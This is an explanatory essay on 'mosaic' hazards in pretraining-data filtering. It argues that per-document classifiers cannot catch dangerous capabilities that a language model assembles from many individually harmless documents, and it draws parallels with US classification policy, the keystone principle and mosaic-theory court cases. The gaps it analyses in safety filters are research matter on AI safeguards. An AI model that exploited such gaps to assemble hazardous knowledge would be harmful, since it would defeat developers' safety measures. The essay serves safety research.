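# Mosaic and aggregation hazards in pretraining data

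## What a document label judges and what it leaves out

Mosaic and aggregation hazards in pretraining data arise when a language model can learn something dangerous from many documents together that no single document contains. Government officials who decide what to keep secret have argued since at least the 1950s about whether a collection of harmless papers can amount to a secret. The same question came up again when AI developers began removing dangerous material from training text, because they usually judge the text one document at a time, while the model learns from all of it.

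### Pretraining, and why developers filter before it

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first collect and clean the data, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

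The pretraining corpus is the text used to pretrain a model. Even a research corpus is too large for people to check, so software does it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of modest size on 409,935,485 web documents, about 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

Some pretraining text would help a person do serious harm. A developer can keep it out of the corpus, or can let the model learn it and then train the model not to reveal it. The main argument for keeping it out is that removing it later works badly. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, note that "unlearning" methods struggle to remove knowledge from a finished model without damaging its other abilities. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can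 download the weights, switch off any external safeguard and retrain the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep such models benign after modification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares data curation to "inherently safe design", the engineering practice of taking a hazard out of a product before adding guards around it.

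Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but what they remove varies a good deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material its developer removed, and describes detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

### How a filter works

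A filter for dangerous knowledge starts from a hazard criterion, the written rule for which content counts as hazardous. Chen and colleagues call theirs a constitution. Instead of writing their own rule, O'Brien and colleagues targeted an existing public test of proxy knowledge (knowledge related to a dangerous subject but safe to publish) and the scientific papers behind the test's questions. They say they did not confront the problem of drawing a precise boundary.

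A classifier, a smaller program trained on labelled examples, gives each document *d* a score *h(d)*, which is higher the more the document resembles hazardous content. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. The document label is the resulting verdict on one document, hazardous or not.

To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues searched documents for 6,178 technical terms before using the classifier. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 91% of the corpus, passed without further review. In one version of the pipeline, the classifier then examined the rest; a stricter version discarded them all. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 raised the share of documents removed from about 2% to about 5% in the scientific and instructional text that the models saw late in training.

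Engineers grade such a filter by its precision, the share of removed documents that were hazardous, and its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removed. The term search had a recall of about 98% and a precision between 44% and 58% on test sets rich in biology papers, so roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 for their two best classifiers on test documents written by a language model. When they added the higher-scoring classifier as a second check on real pretraining text, the filter did worse, and they suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

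Lowering a filter's threshold raises recall but lowers precision, so the filter removes more text that it should keep. Rathi and Radford describe this loss in terms of a forget domain, the subject matter a filter is meant to remove, and a retain domain, the subject matter it is meant to leave intact. In their experiments, medicine stood in for the dangerous subject and biology for the useful subject close to it. A filter that removes medical text too aggressively also removes biology text.

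Precision and recall both count individual documents. A recall of 100% means the filter caught every document that is hazardous by itself. Neither metric covers documents that are hazardous only in combination.

### The worst-document rule

If removing every high-scoring document is supposed to make the corpus safe, then the hazard of the corpus must be the hazard of its worst document. For a corpus *C*:

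H(C) = max h(d), over all documents d in C

Under this rule, removing every document that scores above the threshold guarantees that the largest remaining score, and therefore H(C), is at or below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same rule within long documents. Many documents were too long for their classifier, so they cut these into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Each document's score was therefore that of its highest-scoring chunk, and a document whose two halves were harmless apart but hazardous together could have passed.

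The labelling step presupposes the formula, but developers need not believe it. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both tested their models after training, which would be pointless if a clean set of labels were conclusive.

A combination hazard breaks it. This is a dangerous capability that several documents supply jointly and none supplies alone. For a set *S* of documents:

H(S) > h(d), for every d in S

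Suppose a filter's threshold is 0.5 and three documents score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the filter keeps them all. Suppose a single page containing everything the three jointly supply would score 0.8. In security classification, such a page is called a compilation, meaning existing items of information gathered into one document. A good classifier would catch that page, but nobody has written it. The corpus instead holds the same content spread across three documents, each correctly labeled.

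In the example every score is right and the error comes from taking the maximum, so a better classifier would not fix it. A better classifier would fix an ordinary mistake, such as a score of 0.1 for a document that deserves 0.8. Labeling smaller units doesn't help much either. Rathi and Radford label individual tokens rather than whole documents, which catches a dangerous sentence in an otherwise innocent article and spares the rest, but their method still looks for pieces that are objectionable on their own.

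A developer also cannot run the classifier on every combination of documents. The filtering run of O'Brien and colleagues took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Their corpus contains about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs of documents, or about 200 million times as many pairs as documents, so classifying every pair at the same speed would take more than 800,000 years, and triples would take far longer. Any workable rule therefore has to specify in advance which combinations matter. That requires a definition of H for a set of documents, which the procedure above does not provide.

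### Three ways in which harmless items add up

In a 1959 bulletin, the US Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of American nuclear secrets, warned that apparently unclassified data may reveal classified information through association or by disclosing a significant quantity or rate. The chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information* reprints part of the bulletin. It also quotes guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of civilian nuclear power, under which the fact that information is complete for its intended purpose may itself be classified.

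Association means that two facts together reveal a link. For example, a town newspaper reports that an anonymous donor paid for the new swimming pool on the day she sold her bakery, and a trade gazette names the seller of the only bakery sold in the town that week. Neither item identifies the donor on its own, but anyone who has both can tell who she is. *NCSC Technical Report*, a study by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives a similar example from database security, in which an employee's name and a salary figure are each unclassified but the pairing is sensitive.

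Quantity is a hazard when many small records together reveal a sensitive total. Suppose a café owner does not want a rival to know her turnover. One morning's delivery note, "40 rolls, 6 litres of milk", is of no use to the rival, but a year of notes gives a fair estimate of the café's trade. No single note reveals the turnover, so a rule that looks for one revealing document is hard to apply. Ashby and colleagues call this cardinal aggregation and considered it harder to control than sensitive pairings. Good database design could deal with pairings, but effective ways to enforce a limit on the number of records were still a matter for research.

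Completeness means that every step of a procedure is present, but the steps are scattered over many places. Suppose a baker keeps her plum cake recipe secret. A former apprentice mentions in an interview that the plums soak overnight in cold tea. A flour merchant's page names the flour she buys, and the oven temperature appears in a complaint about her electricity bill. The rest of the nine steps are also in print somewhere. Each step is stated plainly, so a reader has nothing to deduce. The recipe is protected only because nobody has all nine pages or knows that the nine steps make up the whole recipe.

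Real cases mix these. Someone who collects the steps of the plum cake must also use association to recognise that the apprentice and the flour merchant are talking about the same cake.

### A model as a reader

Scattering protects the recipe from people because they have limited time and read few electricity complaints. A language model differs from a human reader in three ways.

Someone prying has to suspect that the flour merchant's page matters before looking for it, but a model is trained on that page along with the rest of the corpus. The model may still retain little of a detail that occurs once in 500 billion tokens.

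Training also doesn't keep documents separate. O'Brien and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens for each update to the weights, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each update combined some 2,000 sequences of mostly unrelated text. Small amounts of one kind of text can add up in the weights. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on English documents, some of which contained a stray French phrase or two, and turned out to have basic French. An "English" label would have been fair for nearly every one of those documents. The case illustrates only this accumulation, since each phrase was visibly French and labelling single tokens could have caught it. In a looser parallel from image models, *No Safe Dose* (2026) attributes some unsafe pictures to a model's ability to compose them from individually safe training images, though only an automatic labeller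 had judged those images safe.

Finally, a model may make a connection during use that it never formed in training. Bengio and colleagues describe reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so can solve problems that they could not solve with a quick reply. A model might also make such a connection without writing any steps. Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for drawing conclusions from facts that were in the training data but are not in the prompt (the text a user gives the model).

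We don't yet know how much this happens with real corpora. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites experiments on out-of-context reasoning as a sign that models have a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from pieces of their training data. It also lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from benign data that a filter has approved.

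### Where the judgement could fall instead

When documents labeled safe are dangerous together, one response is that at least one label was wrong, because the keystone principle forbids dividing classified information so that every part is unclassified. Adherents of the mosaic theory, which holds that individually insignificant items can together reveal a secret, would judge the collection as well as its members. A more formal approach looks for sets of facts from which a dangerous fact follows, wherever in the corpus they appear. Others would judge whole topics, and either remove a subject or limit how much of it the corpus covers. The remaining option is to test whether the trained model has the capability that the filter was supposed to prevent.

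## The case that correct labels on the pieces are enough

Arvin Quist (1993), in *Security Classification of Information*, gave a full defence of the view that a dangerous collection always contains a mislabelled piece. He was the classification officer at the Oak Ridge K-25 Site, which a contractor ran for the US Department of Energy. His chapter on the subject, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, began as a report in 1991 and was published as an article in the National Classification Management Society's journal *Viewpoints* in 1992. The journal's editor wrote that many readers supported the article's conclusion, but that a decade of debates suggested other members of the society did not.

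Quist proposes that officials leave a compilation unclassified if all its components, including contextual information, are unclassified and the compiler has added no substantive information. If such a compilation seems to reveal a secret, somebody probably made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify one or more of the components.

He deliberately chose dull examples, including a township map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between a state's cities, and a directory that alphabetizes a jumbled file of names and addresses. A clerk could make any of them. They are useful because somebody has gathered and ordered the material, but they add nothing to what was already known about land, roads or residents.

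Quist covers association separately from compilation, in the chapter *Classification of Associations of Information*. Suppose a secret plant has a secret interest in a narrow technology, and an expert in that technology visits. The expert's name is not secret, but the visitor log would reveal the plant's interest, so officials classify the visit. Experts on the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, often travelled under assumed names for this reason. Compilation and association have separate rules, but in both cases officials find the particular item that reveals the secret, such as the log entry, and let the rest circulate.

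### The keystone principle

The main argument comes from the keystone principle. In a 1958 bulletin, the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified", and concluded that if an area of information is secret overall, at least some of the data in it must be secret too. The Department of Energy later told its classifiers not to subdivide classified nuclear information so far that every component, context included, is unclassified. Quist imagines a secret photograph cut into jigsaw pieces. If anyone can assemble the whole picture from the unclassified pieces, at least one of those pieces should have been classified.

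If t is the threshold above which a set of documents S counts as dangerous, the principle reads:

if H(S) > t, at least one document in S carries the label "hazardous"

A set in which no document carries the label therefore has H(S) ≤ t, so removing every labelled document would leave no dangerous set of any size. The worst-document rule cannot guarantee this when classifiers evaluate each document alone.

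The logic is valid, but the premise is an instruction to classifiers, so the conclusion holds only where they have followed it. The principle is also hard to argue against, because any dangerous collection of unclassified parts counts as proof of an earlier classification mistake. It is better read as a decision to fix such mistakes by correcting the labels on the parts. Read that way, it has lasted. The Department of Energy (2022) reaffirmed keystones as a way to understand which portions of information need protection, and revised its list of them.

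The Commission's 1959 bulletin, which warned about revealing quantities, applied the same remedy to production and shipping records. Officials were to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out a revealing total from the rest. The Commission did not regard this as overclassification, since officials should judge a record partly by what it reveals together with other classified information.

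Withholding one piece protects a recipe better than it protects a quantity. The baker with nine scattered steps can protect her plum cake by withholding one step, provided nobody can guess it. The café owner can hide her exact yearly turnover by withholding a single delivery note, but a rival who has every second note can double their total and come close. To prevent a good estimate, she would have to withhold nearly all of them. It isn't obvious how many would be enough, and officials who classify documents have raised the same question about the locations of missile silos.

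The historical support is weaker than the two bulletins might suggest. Quist gives no reference for either because both were once classified, so readers depend on his extracts. His 1991 report also quotes a 1950 letter in which the Commission took the opposite position, telling a contractor to give files of Secret documents Top Secret protection if together they would allow an accurate estimate of Top Secret information. Quist cites the letter as an example of improper classification.

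### The adversary who can make the same list

If officials leave the individual items unprotected, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. Classifying the government's own copy then costs money and protects nothing. Quist adds that people lose respect for classification when it covers things that officials plainly cannot protect. His example is the Department of Defense, which classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in research. He argues that if the trends are secret, the department should classify the titles. In 1956, a committee advising the Secretary of Defense had objected that classifying such compilations was an "attempt to do the impossible".

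He also cites Executive Order 12356, which then governed classification, in support. Officials could classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, and he argues that unmarked papers kept outside secure storage are not under government control in the required sense. This argument is weak because the order lists ownership, production and control as alternatives, and the government had certainly produced its own project titles.

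Later officials took a less absolute view of what an adversary can get. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), from a group led by Albert Narath, advised against automatically declassifying leaked information, because secrecy may still keep it from some adversaries. The department's current regulations, in *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), also require a review of material drawn from the open literature, since published sources may contain information that is still classified.

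The adversary argument does not apply well to a pretraining corpus. O'Brien and colleagues filtered web documents, which a determined person could find without a model. If that made filtering pointless, there would be no reason to remove even a page that is dangerous by itself. Developers who filter must believe that the effort of finding and understanding a page offers some protection. If so, the effort of finding nine pages also offers some protection, which a model removes by supplying all nine.

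Quist considered an exception for compilations that take substantial effort. Governments classify scientific data that an adversary could obtain by ordinary methods, if publishing it would save the adversary a lot of work. A Manhattan Project declassification guideline set the threshold at 15 person-years. Quist rejected the exception because producing such data takes scientific expertise, while a compilation takes only labour. A developer who thinks that labour deters people has reason to disagree with him.

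### Why zeros are supposed to add up to zero

The next argument is arithmetical. Executive Order 12356 defined three levels of classification by the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and extremely grave damage for Top Secret. Quist assigns a damage of 1 to the release of one Confidential item. An unclassified item causes no damage, by definition, so it gets 0. If damage adds up, then:

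D(S) = sum of D(d), over all items d in S

However many unclassified items S contains, D(S) is 0.

This assumes the point in dispute, because damage adds up in this way only when each item does its harm separately, and in a combination hazard the items don't. Quist can reply only by repeating the keystone principle, that a delivery note that helps to reveal a secret total should never have been given a zero. The sum therefore gives the principle no independent support.

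A filter doesn't deal in zeros either. The documents it keeps have low scores, and small amounts above zero can add up.

Quist partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that his arithmetic might fail if officials had to weigh risks against benefits, because the risks of several items can be independent and fully additive while some of the benefits are identical and should be counted only once. Suppose ten web pages explain the same useful fact, each page adds a different slightly risky detail, and each has a benefit of 5 and a risk of 2. Each page is worth keeping when judged alone. Together they carry a risk of 20 but a benefit of only 5, since a reader needs the useful fact once. Quist maintains that his other arguments still hold. But filtering a corpus means weighing risks against benefits, so his exception usually applies.

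### Parallels in trade secret and copyright law

Quist then turns to trade secret and copyright law. A manufacturer cannot claim a trade secret in a series of common workshop practices unless the combination is unique, and Quist takes "unique" to mean that someone contributed a special insight to it. Copyright protects a compiler's selection or arrangement of facts but leaves the facts themselves free, and most American courts do not count the labour of collecting them. He concludes that in both fields a compilation is protected because of the judgement that went into it.

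The parallels are looser than he suggests. By his own account, a compiler can earn copyright by arranging facts systematically, which under his classification rule adds nothing of substance. Trade secret law also supports the other side, since courts accept that a secret can consist entirely of parts in the public domain if the unified process is unique and gives a competitive advantage. The plum cake recipe may well qualify. We can infer little about non-obvious combinations from a rule against trade secrets in obvious ones. In any case, copyright and trade secret law determine who may profit from information, while filtering decisions have to be based on what a reader could do with it.

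### The expert who has read everything

An official who looked at each paper in isolation would often break the keystone principle without noticing. Quist therefore insists that classifiers always assume the recipient is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information already released as unclassified. Guidance for classifiers should cover every inference that such an expert could draw. The view that correct labels are enough depends mostly on this safeguard. When Quist calls an item unclassified, he means that the expert could learn nothing secret from it, even by combining it with everything else in circulation.

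On this understanding, the right label for a page can change over time. The complaint about the baker's electricity bill is harmless while the other eight steps are private, but once they are in print, it completes the recipe and should be withheld. A government cannot recall what it has released, but a developer can remove any of the nine pages before training starts, including one that passed an earlier check, because the corpus doesn't reach the model until then.

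Labeling very small units makes it harder to keep the expert reader in mind. Quist noticed that the Department of Defense, which was readier than the Department of Energy to classify compilations, also marked every paragraph of a document with its own classification. The Department of Energy did not do this for nuclear secrets, partly because a paragraph's classification depends on the paragraphs around it. He suspects that officials who mark paragraphs separately overlook links between them, notice the links when the paragraphs sit side by side, and then invoke the compilation doctrine to correct errors that their own marking caused.

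He calls this an oversimplification and gives no count of such errors. Still, the current regulations in the eCFR are consistent with the worry. Marking by paragraph is optional for most nuclear secrets and prohibited when officials classify something as a compilation. If a document does carry paragraph marks and contains two facts that are secret only in association, each paragraph that holds one of them must take the classification of the association.

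Labelling web documents one by one is like marking the paragraphs of a single document separately. A good share of what looks like combination hazard may come from this labelling method. If so, finer labels would make the problem worse unless each labeller also saw the context. Rathi and Radford's token labels would give a human checker even less text to look at.

### Sixty items and fifty items

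Compilations of information that is already classified raise a different problem, because the items have damage values above zero. Under the accepted rule, which is the same as the worst-document rule, such a compilation takes the level of its most highly classified item. Quist tries out an alternative that adds up the items' damage values, with 1 for a Confidential item, 100 for a Secret item, and 10,000 for a Top Secret item. A report with 100 different Confidential items would then cause as much damage as one Secret item, so officials should mark it Secret. The items must differ in substance, because a list of 100 codes that all open the same computer system does little more damage than one code.

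He then takes two reports, one with 60 Confidential items and the other with 50, all different. Neither reaches 100, so both are correctly Confidential. Someone cleared for Confidential nuclear information but not for Secret could read both and would then know 110 items, which together are Secret under the new rule. Should the security office request a higher clearance for this employee, or penalise whoever supplied the reports? Quist thought the rule was sound in theory but expected such situations to occur all the time. In the 1991 version, he also said that the ratio between the levels was a matter of policy and could as easily be 10 as 100, and he recommended against adopting the rule.

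Aggregation is a problem because officials label individual reports, while readers combine information from many of them, and no security office can track what each employee has read. That obstacle is much smaller for a language model, because the developer has only one model to track and a list of its training data, and could in principle add up the risks of everything on that list.

Assigning the values would still be difficult, and a naive sum over a whole corpus would be useless. If each document in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus contributed only 0.001, the total would be about 410,000, nearly all of it from text unrelated to any hazard. The sum would have to include only related documents and count repeated information once. Even then, it would not detect a completed procedure, in which the ninth step matters far more than the first.

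### Is a model a clerk or an expert?

Quist allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items when the compiler has added something of substance. An expert might do this by selecting the reliable figures, as the editors of the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics* do, or by listing everything and adding critical comments, as in a scientific review article. Officials should then classify the result if the added material, or its association with the existing material, is secret. The current regulations in the eCFR are broader because they say that selection, arrangement or completeness may add enough value to justify classification, although a classification guide must cover the case or a senior official must approve it. Quist would have treated alphabetical arrangement as clerical work that adds nothing of substance.

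How reassuring his rule is about language models depends on whether a model counts as a clerk. By his tests, a clerk uses no judgement to select or discard items, adds no information that the items lack, and leaves the total store of knowledge unchanged.

Training looks like clerical work, because the model learns from reliable and unreliable text alike and no subject expert weighs one page against another during training. The developer selects documents beforehand, but mostly for general quality. The resulting weights are not even a compilation in his sense, because they are not an orderly arrangement of anything.

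In use, however, a capable model is an expert compiler by these definitions. Suppose three pages disagree about how long the plums should soak, and a user asks a model. To give one answer, the model has to favour one page over the others, as a handbook editor does. If the user asks whether the flour merchant's page is trustworthy, a good answer is a critical comment. A poor model will choose badly and add nothing of value, so the classification depends on how capable the model is.

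Plain deduction is a separate case. In criticising a court decision that went against his rule, Quist argued that a fact that follows from the individual items is not an "added factor". So a model that works out who paid for the swimming pool from the newspaper and the trade gazette has added nothing in his sense. A labeller who imagined an expert reader should have foreseen the inference and removed one of the two pages.

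His exception is only a limited problem for models. No label on a document can cover what an expert adds later, and a human editor's judgement comes partly from years in a laboratory, which are not among the handbook's sources. But a model's expertise comes mostly from the corpus itself, with some from post-training and sometimes more from material in the user's prompt. An ideal expert could therefore have derived most of what the model adds from the same documents.

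Correct labels on the pieces can therefore be enough if labellers imagine a reader at least as capable as the model. Labelling each page only on its own content is not enough, because it assumes that whoever compiles the pages adds no expertise. Labels would also go out of date, since a corpus that was safe for one model might need new labels before a developer trained a more capable one on it.

### What the rule would ask of labellers

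For a pretraining corpus, the view implies that labellers should judge each document as an expert would who had read everything else the corpus will contain. One way to apply this is to take the documents in some order and build up a kept set K, which starts empty:

keep d if H(K with d added) ≤ t; otherwise label d hazardous and remove it

Every addition must pass the test, so the final K is at or below the threshold. This guarantee is only as reliable as the expert's judgement of H.

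The order in which the pages arrive affects what the developer loses. If the electricity complaint is the last of the nine plum cake pages to arrive, the developer loses only that complaint, but if a general textbook on ovens arrives last, the developer loses the textbook and much of the retain domain with it. The keystone principle requires only that some piece be removed, and leaves it to an algorithm to find the piece whose removal loses the least.

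According to Department of Energy figures, the department had 276 certified classifiers in 2022 and its nuclear weapons agency had 258. They may classify documents only in the subjects for which they hold certificates. A classifier with broad authority must pass more than 30 practical tests covering nearly 50 classification guides and renew the certificate every two years. If all 534 divided O'Brien and colleagues' corpus among themselves and spent one minute on each document, they would need more than six working years, and would have no time to consider each document alongside the other 410 million.

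Automation doesn't remove the difficulty. The same page can be hazardous in one corpus and harmless in another, so each of a classifier's training examples would have to include the documents around it. Test sets of isolated documents, such as those Chen and colleagues used for their F1 scores, cannot measure how well a classifier judges a page in context. A preliminary search for technical terms could also discard the evidence. A search for baking vocabulary, for example, would probably miss a complaint about an electricity bill.

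In government classification, specialists work out the inferences once and record the results in guides, which certified classifiers then apply to documents. The Department of Energy had 128 such guides in 2022, and the 88 that covered national security information contained 3,374 topics. A developer could copy this by having experts list the key pieces of information for each dangerous capability. The classifier's hazard criterion would then cover those pieces, even on otherwise innocent pages. Checking pages against a list would be much more practical than making hundreds of millions of contextual judgements.

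The list would then leave open any route to the capability that the experts had missed. It would also be sensitive. Quist could not cite a source for the department's wording of the keystone principle, because every guide that contained it was classified or marked for official use only. A developer's guide to the keystones of a dangerous capability would be an expert compilation in Quist's sense, and the developer would have to keep it secret too.

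## The case that a harmless collection can itself be hazardous

Quist's rule never became general American policy. Most nuclear weapons data falls under a separate law, but officials classify other national security information under an executive order. The current one, President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), permits what Quist opposed. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards for secrecy and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

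The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, named the order as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

Earlier presidents' orders differed on this point. Executive Order 12065 barred officials from classifying a reference to a secret document if the reference disclosed nothing secret. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist infers that a list of harmless titles could not have been secret under that order. Executive Order 12356, which replaced it in 1982, let officials consider the damage an item could do "in the context of other information". Some classifiers took the phrase as official recognition of the compilation theory, while Quist thought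 it covered only associations. The present clause is at least as old as Executive Order 13292, the order before Obama's. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, quoted identical wording from that order.

### What the clause requires

Let R(d) be the facts that a reader can learn from one item, and R(S) the facts that the same reader can learn from the whole collection S. Officials may classify S if there is a fact r such that:

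r is in R(S), r is in no R(d) for any item d in S, and disclosing r would damage national security

In the case of the anonymous donor, r is the donor's name. An official applying the clause could leave the newspaper and the trade gazette in circulation and restrict only a page that puts the two side by side.

The clause doesn't require adding up the damage done by each item, so Quist's argument that zeros sum to zero doesn't apply. A large collection of unclassified records stays unclassified if gathering them together reveals nothing further. The classifying official must also be able to identify or describe the damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt.

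The wording suits association best. A café's yearly turnover is a "relationship" among its delivery notes only in a loose sense. The nine steps of the plum cake are even harder to fit under the wording, because each is already stated somewhere. An official would have to argue that the hidden relationship is that the steps together make up one complete recipe.

Much of the disagreement with Quist is about who is assumed to be reading the single item. Quist assumes a well-read expert, who can identify the donor from the gazette notice alone, so r is already in R(d) and the clause adds nothing. A reader without that background can infer r only from the combination. The clause is useful to the extent that officials judge items as this second reader would, and they often do.

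### Instructions to classifiers

The US Navy's *OPNAVINST 5513.4E* (July 2008) required officials with the power to classify to consider classification by compilation whenever they updated a classification guide, the rulebook staff use to mark documents. The stated reason was the large volume of data on the Navy's networks and websites. A pretraining corpus raises the same concern about how much text is gathered in one place.

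The Department of the Navy (2016) recorded the cancellation of those instructions that June. Naval staff now follow the executive order and the Department of Defense manual, under a policy the Department of the Navy (2019) adopted.

Quist quotes an older version of the department's guidance, which treated compilations as normally unclassified but allowed exceptions "in unusual circumstances", when the combination supplied an "added factor". Under the manual issued by DoD (2012) and amended in January 2025, anyone who copies a passage out of a document classified by compilation must check the document's explanation of its classification to find out how to mark the passage. If the explanation doesn't settle it, they must ask whoever wrote the document. Such a rule makes sense only because the pieces may be harmless alone, and following it requires a written record of why the whole was secret.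 A developer who discarded a group of pages because of what they jointly revealed would need a similar record, or nobody could later tell which pages were fit to use.

Software may soon take over part of this work. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the deputy secretary of the department, now called the Department of War, ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools in October 2026, with a limited version due within 180 days. The Air Force had earlier described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and a manual process with high error rates. A program that judged those pages one at a time would, like a corpus filter, miss hazards that appear only when pages are combined.

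### The mosaic in court

Judges developed the mosaic theory in disputes over what the government may withhold. Many of these disputes began with a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. The most relevant exemption, reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers material that officials may keep secret under criteria set by an executive order and that is "in fact properly classified". Judges therefore have at least some say in whether a classification was proper.

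In United States v. Marchetti (1972), the government sought an injunction requiring Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, to submit his writing about the agency for review before publication. The appeals court upheld the injunction for classified information, but not for information that was unclassified or that the government had officially disclosed. The judges declined to review each secrecy decision themselves, reasoning that the significance of one item often depends on knowing many others, and that something trivial to an uninformed reader may matter a great deal to someone who knows the broader context.

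The image of the mosaic comes from Halkin v. Helms (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued intelligence officials over the National Security Agency's warrantless interception of international messages, which used watchlists from other agencies that included about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the agency had intercepted their messages. The trial judge let their claims about one of two programmes go ahead because much about it was already public. The appeals court reversed him, which left the plaintiffs without the evidence they needed. The public reports had not identified the targets, and the judges thought that confirming or denying each name would help a foreign intelligence service, whose work they compared to "the construction of a mosaic" out of thousands of innocuous pieces.

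The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in CIA v. Sims (1985). The requesters asked for the names of the institutions and researchers that took part in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The justices let the agency withhold both under a statute that protects intelligence sources. A university's name is not itself a source, but an observer might use it to identify the researcher.

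In all three cases the government protected a small item because someone could combine it with other information. Quist asks classifiers to do the same, and he quotes the passages from Marchetti and Halkin in his footnotes. Those passages support the factual claim that a harmless-looking item can matter, which neither side disputes. They don't settle whether officials may release the individual items but restrict the collection.

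### Lists of titles and a table of ratings

That question came up in court in disputes over lists. For several years the Defense Department had published indexes of the titles of its technical reports, and the titles were unclassified even where the reports were secret. It then began to classify the indexes, using the argument about research trends that Quist rejected. In Florence v. Department of Defense (1976), a district court ordered it to release every unclassified entry. Since that covered every title, the department released the whole document. The court never considered whether the department had been entitled to classify the compilation, so the case was a practical defeat for the compilation theory but gives little guidance on its merits.

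In Halperin v. National Security Council (1978), the requester sought the number and exact titles of two series of presidential policy memoranda issued since January 1969. When the council refused, the requester asked for only the unclassified titles, and the council refused again. Its staff secretary swore that the unclassified titles together would show a foreign analyst which issues gravely concerned the United States and how its government reacted to world events. The court held that the list was "reasonably classified in full, unclassified titles included", but left the requester free to ask later for the same titles in scrambled order.

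That reservation suggests that the danger lay mainly in the sequence and dates, which could let an analyst match each memorandum to that week's events. Quist counts the dates as information added by the compiler, so he regards the decision as consistent with his rule. The decision also fits the executive order's clause, with the timing of policy as the relationship revealed.

Taylor v. Department of the Army (1982) is the hardest of these cases for him. A newspaper reporter asked for four ratings of the resources available to each of the Army's 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The Army refused, arguing that the regulation covered only the raw data and that the full table was a compilation with an added factor. The district judge ordered release, pointing out that different people could get around the compilation problem by requesting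 the ratings unit by unit. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and turned it down.

The appeals court sided with the Army. It relied on sworn statements by three generals that the Army had always regarded the information as classified, and it deferred to the Army's reading of its own rules. Quist was criticizing this decision when he complained about "added factors", since the Army's combat potential follows from the ratings themselves. He is right about the logic, but by that logic the ratings should have been secret from the start. The Army apparently agreed, since immediately after refusing the reporter it changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, as the keystone principle recommends.

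In American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense (1987), a Quaker organisation sought the bulletins of technical abstracts to which the indexes in Florence belonged. The appeals court accepted the compilation theory, which it described as classification in context, but sent the case back to determine whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that anyone could read in a public library. By the time the lower court took up the case again, the department had replaced the bulletins with a version that omitted some of the information. The requester argued that the old bulletins could be trimmed in the same way, but the lower court still refused to order their release.

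These decisions show that American judges will accept the argument when officials make it under oath. They are weaker evidence that the argument was correct, because judges defer heavily to agencies on national security, and the judges in these cases had little way to check whether an adversary could have used the lists as the affidavits claimed.

### When no single item is to blame

A better reason to accept the theory is that the harm from a combination often can't be attributed to any one part. Identifying the donor takes both the newspaper's story about the swimming pool and the gazette's notice about the bakery. People also have ordinary reasons to read both, since a supplier needs to know who now owns the bakery. Quist would have a classifier withhold one of the two, but the notice contributes no more to the harm than the story does.

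Sharing the blame equally doesn't help. Suppose the pair would score 0.8 on the filter's scale and the threshold is 0.5. Each page's share is 0.4, so the filter keeps both. In general, for n items that are all necessary, each one's share is:

H(S) / n

If a filter divides a hazard score of at most 1 equally among the pages that together create the hazard, no page in a combination of two or more can exceed a threshold of 0.5, so the filter removes none of them. If it instead assigns the whole score to one page, the choice of page is arbitrary, yet the score is recorded as a property of that page.

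The drawback of that choice grows when one item belongs to many combinations. The gazette reports every business sale in the district. If it could help unmask fifty anonymous donors, officials following the keystone principle would have to withhold either the gazette or something about each of the fifty. Under the compilation clause, they could leave all of this material unrestricted and restrict only the pages on which somebody had made the match, which is an advantage for a government with many legitimate readers.

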